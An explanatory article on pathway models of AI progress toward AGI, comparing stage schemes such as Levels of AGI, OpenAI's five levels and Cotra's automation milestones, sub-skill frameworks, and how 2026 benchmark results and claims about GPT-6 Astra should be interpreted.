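# Pathway models from current AI to AGI, and how they can be used to interpret benchmark progress

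## What a pathway model is, and why a benchmark score needs one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive work. A pathway model is an explicit account of how AI development could get there from current systems. It specifies the endpoint, the stages or abilities along the way, how these depend on one another, how fast they improve, and what test scores to expect from a system at each point. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Forecasters need a pathway model to interpret benchmark scores. Few complete pathway models exist. Most published work supplies one or two of the parts, and readers fill in the rest with their own assumptions.

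Suppose that the best AI system scores 5% on a hard reasoning test one year and 95% the next. Someone who believes that novel reasoning is the last thing AI lacks will conclude that AGI is near. Someone who believes that AGI also needs long-term memory and reliable planning will conclude that developers have met one of several requirements, and that the others may take twenty years. A third person may suspect that the questions leaked into the training data, or that developers found a trick that works only on this type of puzzle. All three accept the scores but disagree about what AI still needs to reach AGI, or about what the test measures, and the scores alone cannot settle either dispute.

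Something close to this has happened with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out each rule from a few examples. François Chollet and colleagues released it in 2025 as a harder successor to an earlier test, meant to be less open to brute-force methods, but scores still rose quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reported that by 20 February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%. They could not tell whether the gains came from better abstract reasoning or from cleverer approaches to the puzzles' particular structure. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes ARC-AGI-2 as "more or less a puzzle game" and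 a deliberately low bar. On that view, a high score would mark only incremental progress. People who expect larger versions of current systems to be enough for AGI can cite the same scores as evidence, since Sarma and colleagues count robust performance on unfamiliar reasoning tasks among the observations that would support that view.

### Terms for the route, and the choice of endpoint

The endpoint of a pathway model is the precisely defined version of AGI, or of a milestone near it, that the model leads to. A stage is a named position on the way there, defined by what a system can do, such as completing a month-long software project unaided. A regime is a part of the route in which the constraints and the process of improvement stay the same. For example, systems might pass through several stages while progress depends mainly on larger training runs, then enter a new regime once AI does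 most of the research. A sub-skill is a component ability that AGI needs according to the model, such as long-term memory or planning. A pathway is one possible sequence of regimes or sub-skills from current systems to the endpoint, together with the assumptions it needs. One model may contain several rival pathways.

The definition of AGI at the top of this section is too loose to serve as an endpoint. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, including systems that perform most economically valuable work, systems that automate nearly all of AI research, and AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

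Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025, the median estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this 69-year gap to substance, since they take full automation to require deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap as an example of framing effects in surveys. Their own description of high-level machine intelligence is inconsistent. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means systems that carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. Some of the gap is probably an artefact of the wording, so it would be a mistake to read the 69 years as the time that the last stretch of automation will take.

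Endpoints also differ in the kind of event they refer to. A capability appears first inside the company that built it, then in widely used products, and later still in productivity or labour markets. When American factories electrified, gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. But they note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. A benchmark score is direct evidence only about the researcher's forecast.

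Even with a fixed definition of AGI, a benchmark score is not enough to tell how far away AGI is. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. A few years might be enough if the remaining skills improve with every new model, as the others did, but the 80% can't be used to estimate a date if the rest includes an ability that nobody knows how to build.

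### The five parts

A small case makes the parts of a pathway model easier to see. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, considered how one would judge whether AI could take over the job of a customer service worker, which calls for both perception and language. A pathway model for that job would have to state the following, and so would one for AGI:

1. An endpoint. This might be a system that handles a full shift of enquiries with no human help and no more errors than an average employee.
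2. Stages or sub-skills. The stages might run from drafting replies for a person to approve to closing simple cases alone. The sub-skills might include understanding speech, judging a photograph of a damaged product, and remembering what the customer said last week.
3. Dependencies: which of these must come first or help to produce others, and whether they still work when one system has to have them all.
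4. Rates: how fast each ability improves, and in response to what. Computing power, algorithms, training data and research effort are the usual candidates.
5. A measurement model: what scores a system with given abilities should get on given tests.

The measurement model runs from abilities to scores. In symbols, it gives P(s | a), the probability that a system with abilities a gets score s. Someone reading a benchmark has s and wants to know a, and then the distance from a to the endpoint. Bayes' rule supplies the first step:

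P(a | s) ∝ P(s | a) × P(a)

Here P(a) is how probable those abilities were before anyone saw the score. That prior depends on beliefs about rates and dependencies, and estimating the distance to AGI from those abilities also requires the endpoint and a list of what remains. The three readers of the jump from 5% to 95% disagree about different parts of this inference. All of them could agree that a system with human-level reasoning would probably score 95%. The suspicious reader thinks a system without it could score 95% too, and so disputes P(s | a), the measurement model. The other two may accept the same measurement model and disagree only about what remains to be done after human-level reasoning is achieved.

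Existing forecasting methods tend to have only some of these parts. Expert surveys specify an endpoint and ask for a date, but leave the respondents' assumed route unstated. Biological Anchors, a model that Ajeya Cotra built for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, has an endpoint and rates. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points, and projected when that much would become available. The model's date is based on computing power rather than test scores, and Sarma and colleagues observe that it assumes the link between brain-equivalent computation and AGI without demonstrating it. Extrapolations of benchmark trends measure rates well, but they have no defined endpoint because the relation between benchmark scores and general intelligence is unclear.

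### Why such models are stylised

Pathway models are deliberately simplified so that other people can see and test their assumptions. Sarma and colleagues, for example, sort experts into "scaling maximalists", "paradigm shift advocates" and "economic skeptics". They call these ideal types and say that individual experts often hold hybrid views. A type is useful even if no expert matches it exactly, because it links an expected date to the assumptions that produce it.

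Explicit pathway models make disagreements specific. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" (the passage from human-level to far superhuman systems) contains uncertain numbers throughout, but Sarma and colleagues think its main contribution is to make clear which assumptions any takeoff prediction needs. They also think it shows that people who disagree about whether change will be gradual or rapid mostly disagree about how quickly AI can replace human researchers. Explicit models are also easier to correct. In 2022, Cotra's median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and a reader can trace the change to faster progress in algorithms and scaling than the original model had assumed. Brundage thought that even a model without dates would help the public and policymakers if it gave a plausible order in which tasks become easy to automate.

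Biological Anchors is imprecise, since modest changes to its biological estimates can shift its output by decades. Detailed scenarios carry a different risk. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a single path month by month through AI that automates AI research. Defenders of this approach say that it forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics reply, correctly, that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. For example, ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of about 35%. The defenders' best answer is that the steps are not independent, and that other routes may lead to the same endpoint if one step fails. A model with a single pathway cannot represent those other routes, which is a good reason to write down several pathways.

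### Where the idea came from

Brundage, then at Arizona State University, complained that people who argued about technological unemployment or runaway growth in machine intelligence relied on models of AI progress that they rarely specified in enough detail for anyone to check. Research on testing AI was static, describing what a system could do at one moment, and it aimed mainly at producing particular benchmarks and speeding up progress on them. Brundage asked for dynamic models that include time or research effort and explain how benchmarks at different levels fit together. These models would place general intelligence at the top, abilities such as vision and language in the middle, and single tasks at the bottom, much as psychologists arrange the factors of human intelligence. He knew of no detailed roadmap for AI at that time, although a 2009 workshop had begun to sketch one for human-level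 systems.

The levels do not simply add up. One system may be impressive at language and another at perception, but that does not mean anyone can build a single system that is good at both. Brundage suggested accounting for this with interaction terms between abilities, positive where one ability strengthens another and negative where combining them reduces performance. The language and perception example is dated, since current models handle text and images together, but the warning still applies to any checklist of sub-skills on which different systems have ticked different boxes.

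Brundage also preferred the plural "states of the art". A score depends on the hardware, the data, and how much people tuned the system for the task, and the same score represents more progress when it took less tuning. A rise from 5% to 95% at constant cost per question is a different kind of progress from the same rise achieved with a hundred times the computing power.

Five years later Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked experts which questions the field should take up. They used the Delphi technique, in which panel members answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then give ratings. Of the 32 people invited, 15 answered and 12 went on to score the questions from 1 to 5. The question of how to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI systems scored 4.2 for importance but 2.83 for feasibility, against averages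 of 3.83 and 3.35 across all questions. The question of how to decompose abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast scored 4.11 and 3.64. Only nine people scored the question about paths and eleven the one about decomposition, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 0.8 in feasibility is large enough to take seriously. The panel thought it was practicable to break general intelligence into pieces but not, or not yet, to find the route through them. The broad question of how to model AI progress scored slightly below average (3.76 and 3.21), which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took as a possible sign that experts did not agree on the use of models.

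### What is still missing

Sarma and colleagues found that much of this work was still undone in 2026. Their paper is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It is more reliable for identifying gaps than for tallying the evidence.

Several of the gaps concern the forecasting models themselves. Individuals or small teams built the influential ones, and nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested them. Sarma and colleagues want competing models with different structures, because the apparent agreement among forecasts may reflect shared blind spots. They also want a common record of each model's assumptions. Nobody has a track record on AGI that would show whether their forecasts are calibrated, so they propose forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters have made errors even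 in predicting benchmark scores, which is easier than saying what the scores imply. When Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, both AI experts and experienced generalist forecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

The measurement model is the weakest part. Sarma and colleagues call for research that breaks capabilities down into underlying cognitive domains, and for a full mapping between formal definitions of AGI and the indicators that decision-makers can observe. Their table of indicators partly meets this need. It lists ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as tests on which leading models remained well below expert level. They treat progress on these tests as evidence on whether current approaches can achieve genuine reasoning, but give no score at which that evidence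 would become strong. The roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 that they report elsewhere is already hard to reconcile with "well below expert level". Because nobody had agreed beforehand what such a score would imply, forecasters who disagree about current approaches could each accept it without changing their predicted date for AGI.

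## Dividing the route into stages

Forecasters who fix the stages of a route in advance have less room to reinterpret results later. But AI abilities improve more or less continuously, so forecasters need a rule for where one stage ends and the next begins. Google DeepMind ranks systems against percentiles of skilled people. OpenAI sorts them by the kind of work they can do. Ajeya Cotra, who built Biological Anchors, uses how much an industry would slow down if all the people left it. A system can rank high on one of these scales and low on another.

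### What makes a good milestone

Steve Newman lists four requirements for a milestone in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts. It should be clear enough for people to agree on whether a system has reached it. It should matter to AI's progress or effects. It should test the intended ability rather than a proxy. Finally, no system should be able to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

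Milestones that sound demanding can be met in trivial ways that are easy to overlook. A program called Racter met the milestone of "the first book written by an AI" in 1984 with a volume of rambling prose and verse, which probably found a publisher only because a computer had written it. Similarly, a program that only corrects spelling mistakes in documentation could qualify as an AI that contributes to open-source software without supervision, a milestone that might seem to be a step towards AI improving itself.

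Proxies fail for a different reason, which is that an AI can pass a test without the other abilities that people who pass it usually have. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam without the memory and sustained reasoning that legal practice requires. Even a long list of passed milestones can mislead if all of them depend on the same ability. Newman imagines a robot that matches Olympic champions at skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming, and seems close to mastering every Olympic sport until someone notices that it hasn't learned a team sport.

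Newman therefore prefers tests that consist of real work, such as resolving a given share of the open requests on software projects. But the success rate on these tests may stay flat while the systems improve, because once AI can handle an easy request, someone will use it to do so, and only the hard requests will stay open.

### Percentiles of skilled people: Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and is rated either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. It does not need a body,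 and it counts as general if it can do the tasks, even if no one has deployed it. The examples in the paper's grid of performance and generality date from 2023.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
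| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues regard Competent AGI as the best match for most earlier definitions of AGI. They match OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

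A general system's level is the standard it meets on most tasks. It has reached a level if its percentile p is at or above the level's threshold t on at least a share q of all tasks. Morris and colleagues fix t but don't specify the list of tasks or q. They expect q to be very high but below 100%, yet they also write that a system can claim a level for practical purposes by passing "the majority" of a suitable benchmark.

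A system's level depends heavily on q. Suppose a system takes 100 tests. It beats 99% of skilled adults on 60, scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles on 20, and scores below the median on the other 20. If q is 50%, the system is Exceptional AGI. If q is 80%, it is Competent AGI, and if q is 90%, it is only Emerging AGI.

It is therefore normal for a system to be at different levels on different tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged language models Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore Emerging overall. Systems can also skip levels, since one new model may go from the 40th percentile to the 95th. The percentiles describe differences among people, and there is no obvious reason for AI progress to work differently after the 50th or the 90th, so the levels only mark positions on the scale. Morris and colleagues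 suggest a change in how progress works only when they remark that it may speed up once systems can learn new skills.

Nobody can yet show that a system has reached a given level, because the necessary benchmark does not exist. Morris and colleagues deliberately did not propose one. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that require human judgement. They thought it easier to show that a system has not reached a level, since testers only need to find some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

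The two-valued measure of generality has drawn criticism too. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) prefer a graded scale, on which one of the upper grades requires success across most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, counts five grades in all. A graded scale would show a system broadening before it became fully general, which the two-column grid hides.

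Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A tool automates small sub-tasks under full human control, and an agent works entirely by itself. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people deploy a system, not its own capacity for self-direction. Morris and colleagues intended the levels to describe deployment, since greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy but people may still choose less of it for safety. However, they also included a prediction in their scale that fully autonomous personal assistants would come with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence.

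### Kinds of work: OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's scale became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported on a staff meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists five levels: chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with invention; and organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation. Quartz defined two of these levels more strictly. A reasoner matches someone with a doctorate working without tools, and an agent can act for its user for several days. At the time, OpenAI placed itself at the chatbot level, close to the reasoner level.

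Whether a system reaches a level can depend on whether the short or the strict description is used. Almost any program that can book a table "takes actions", but far fewer can work for days without help. "Help with invention" is looser still, because it could include AlphaFold, which helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation. If AlphaFold counts, a system can be an innovator without first being a chatbot. The order of the levels is more plausible if only general systems count, but it is still a guess about which kinds of work AI will master first. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes an OpenAI post that calls the levels "a work in progress", and the published descriptions include neither tests nor pass marks.

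Most of the boundaries are again labels. The innovator level could begin a new regime if the inventions included better AI systems, since AI would then be speeding up its own development. But inventing a new medicine would also meet the level's description, and it would not speed up AI development. The scale also does not mark where AGI falls. An organisation can do far more than any one person, so a system at the top level would be well past human level, and AGI as OpenAI defines it could fall somewhere below that.

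### Removing the people: Cotra's six milestones

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines stages by how much a sector's output would fall if all the people were removed from it. She applies three thresholds to both AI research and AI production. AI production includes the chips, chip factories, equipment makers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems.

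| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no people, AIs still make some progress in research | With no people, AIs and machines still keep up some output |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow research more than losing all the people | Losing the AIs would cut output more than losing all the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Output would rise without people |

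Farming shows how demanding even adequacy is. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines. If the farmers disappeared, however, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because each depends on the other. At the other extreme, AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can at best defer to it on every move, and only adds to the cost.

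The definitions set the order of the stages within each sector, though a new system could cross two thresholds at once. Parity implies adequacy, because AIs that accomplished nothing alone could not outweigh people. Supremacy implies parity as long as the AIs are of any use. The order between sectors, with research before production, is only a forecast. Cotra expects research supremacy to yield AIs that learn physical skills from far less data, after which automating production would mainly require building enough robots and installing AI in enough places. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever sustain itself without people, while Cotra thinks it may happen soon. They discuss the state of humanoid robots and the tacit knowledge of human workers, which bear on production far more than on research.

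Earlier in 2026, Cotra had used a similar test to define the full automation of AI research and development. The leading AI company would pass if it could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure arbitrary and places full automation somewhat beyond parity. A company could pass without having reached parity if, for example, losing the staff slowed progress by 20% and losing the AIs slowed it by only 10%. But AIs that could carry on so well alone would probably already be contributing a great deal.

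Moving the threshold can shift a forecast by years. In April 2026 Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. By those guesses, "automated AI research" was about two, four or five years away, depending on which of the three the phrase meant. If the slowdown from removing people fell steadily from 100% to zero over the three years between adequacy and supremacy, tightening the test from 50% to 25% would add nine months, and tightening it from 90% to 10% would add almost two and a half years. Cotra points out that when a forecast spans only a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple it.

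These milestones come closer to regimes than the other two scales do, because they concern who or what drives progress. Cotra expects that at research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers will be working on AI instead of thousands, and that progress will be much faster as a result.

Cotra's milestones are also very hard to observe. No company will dismiss its researchers to see how the work goes without them, and Cotra concedes that adequacy may pass unnoticed, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that were barely able to do it. The evidence will therefore have to be indirect. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Rising ratings would show progress towards adequacy, but a single task that AIs could not do at all might still halt the research. By Newman's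 criteria, the milestones are relevant and hard to meet in a degenerate way, but difficult to check.

### Where current systems stand

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much the scales differ. On the Levels of AGI, it is probably at least Competent AGI if "most tasks" means a simple majority. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, had already matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Astra also surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. If "most tasks" means 90% or more, Astra's level is uncertain because nobody has tested it on a representative list of tasks. GDPval may itself be a poor proxy, since Epoch AI notes that AI's economic effects remained limited after models had matched the experts.

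Astra ranks higher on the separate autonomy scale. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also looked for food and booked a tennis court. That is close to the autonomous assistant that Morris and colleagues associated with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The more likely explanation seems to be that useful autonomy takes less general ability than they expected, rather than that Astra is far better than Competent, because booking a court does not require the skill of the top 1% of people at most tasks.

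On OpenAI's scale, Astra is an agent, the third level, in the loose sense. It also has some claim to be an innovator, the fourth level, because it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The strict description of an agent requires several days of unattended work, which a short demonstration can't show. Astra may therefore meet the description of the fourth level more clearly than the strict description of the third.

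Cotra's milestones give a much lower placement. People still run the mines, chip factories and power plants, so AI production has not reached adequacy. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had not reached adequacy either, and that teams of agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks. She would not have been shocked to learn she was wrong on either point. OpenAI says that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, but this is not evidence that they could do so without people.

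Better evidence on research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

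If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would advance at about 1.2 times the old rate, 40% slower than now. Anthropic would be at parity if losing all its human researchers would slow it by less than 40%. The acceleration is evidence of how much losing the AIs would slow progress, but not of how much losing the people would, so it leaves both parity and adequacy undecided. It does show that AI can greatly speed up research before anyone can tell whether it could do the work alone. AI may begin to drive progress well before the milestone meant to mark that change. Lifland and colleagues use a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher, which rests on nearly the same comparison as parity. In November 2026 they expected it in 2027.

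Even people with privileged access can disagree on whether a system has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about R&D acceleration. Public tests may not make up for the redacted evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

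### The dispute over an "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. The company's position was less clear. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered Astra the likely onset of AGI, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially calling the model AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks from another outlet in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". AGI was also no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so no agreement required OpenAI to give a precise answer.

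An earlier claim of this kind was that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. Cotra rebutted it in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and called for clearer milestones.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected reactions to Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a business partner of OpenAI, said that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said the definitions of AGI were too unstable to support any verdict. She pointed out that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and that what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant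 marketing term".

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman declared saturated. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Astra scored 63% in one configuration and 99% with a new harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, saw meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, was impressed that Astra built compact symbolic models of the environments, and thought the key question was how robust that ability was. He expected weaker results on open-ended real-world tasks than in domains where a computer can check the answer.

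The disagreement depends partly on the rule for assigning levels, and "Levels of AGI" includes two. Under one, which Walsh's proposal resembles, a system misses a level if it can't do a few ordinary human tasks. Under the other, the majority rule, a few failures at simple tasks would not matter, so the claim that Astra is Competent AGI is defensible. OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar by requiring a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which high scores and a set of demonstrations do not establish.

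Shortly before, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had examined a similar case, the claim that existing systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only if task performance was the standard, and it failed under the Levels of AGI, a psychometric test of abilities and a measure of how efficiently systems learn. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence about the replacement of workers, which was missing. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exact pattern deserves less weight than the finding that the verdict changes with the definition.

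Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that supposedly only an intelligent being could pass, a machine passes it, and people decide that the test did not require intelligence. Enthusiasts can accuse Astra's critics of doing this. The best protection is to agree on the test beforehand, as Marcus and Miles Brundage did at the end of 2024, when they bet on ten tasks. In early September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

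### Can stages describe jagged abilities?

A more basic objection is that stages impose an order that AI abilities do not have. An AI system's abilities can be far above a person's in some areas and below in others, which is called jaggedness. A person who writes excellent legal contracts can almost certainly remember last week's meeting, so we can infer a good deal about their other abilities from their professional rank. The same inference is unsafe for an AI system. Two systems could both be Competent AGI but have opposite weaknesses, and the shared label would hide the facts most useful for predicting what either can do next.

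Morris and colleagues anticipated some of this. They expected systems to straddle levels and recommended that developers publish the mix of levels alongside the overall rating. They also warned that the order in which a system acquires skills affects safety, since it might acquire expert chemistry before sound ethical judgement. A level can then be defended as a summary that gives policymakers a common vocabulary, with the details available to anyone who wants them. That defence is reasonable up to a point, but with q unspecified, a very uneven system can be rated anything from Emerging to Exceptional, as in the example of the 100 tests.

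*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a stricter rule, under which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, learning, memory and tool use. Its score in each family is its worst result across the relevant tests. Strength in one area therefore cannot make up for weakness in another. The drawback is that a system could transform software engineering and mathematics without moving up a level.

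Cotra's approach handles jaggedness best. Under her definition of parity, people can remain better than AIs at many important sub-tasks, and a weakness counts only to the extent that it would slow the work down. Poor memory matters little if AIs can get around it by keeping notes, but if nothing can replace human judgement about which experiment to run, that one gap may bring the work almost to a halt. Parity is again hard to observe, because forecasters can't run the experiment that would test for it and must predict the result from what they know of the separate abilities. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) moves in the same direction, treating the Levels of AGI as a first step and turning to profiles of separate cognitive abilities.

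## Dividing general intelligence into sub-skills

Researchers can describe a jagged system more accurately by scoring its abilities separately. They must decide which abilities to list, how to test each one, and whether to combine the results. Two lists are much more developed than the others. One comes from human intelligence testing and produces a total score out of 100. The other, from Google DeepMind, draws more widely on cognitive science and produces a profile of separate scores.

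### Ten domains from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides these into narrower abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests are based on. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. CHC theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

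Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, and used them to score OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
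| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
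| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain has weighted parts. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other people's beliefs, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage because they could not retain what they learned between sessions. In speed, they scored points for reading, writing and arithmetic but got zero on the other seven tests, such as reaction time.

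The total rose by 30 points in about two years. At that rate it would reach 100 about three years after GPT-5, but that projection is doubtful because storage, retrieval and speed did not improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a full score was unlikely within a year.

The framework specifies the tasks but not the test questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and rephrase the questions in case the developer trained the system on the originals. A system therefore can't score 100 by mastering one fixed dataset. However, two graders may arrive at different totals, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

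The published scores also don't cover the newest models. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the 2025 scores.

Newer results exist for single abilities. ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, mainly measures on-the-spot reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra's 63% is an enormous advance on both, but GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for reasoning, so even perfect reasoning would add only three points to its total.

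### Ten faculties and a human sample

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists eight basic faculties and two composite ones. The basic faculties are perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, suppressing an unhelpful response and switching between approaches. The composite faculties are problem solving and social cognition, each of which requires several basic ones at once.

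Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on a broad set of tasks, most of which each test a single faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers never see them and so can't train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma, should then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result for each faculty is the percentage of these adults whom the system outperforms, with a measure of uncertainty because the system may answer differently when it repeats a task.

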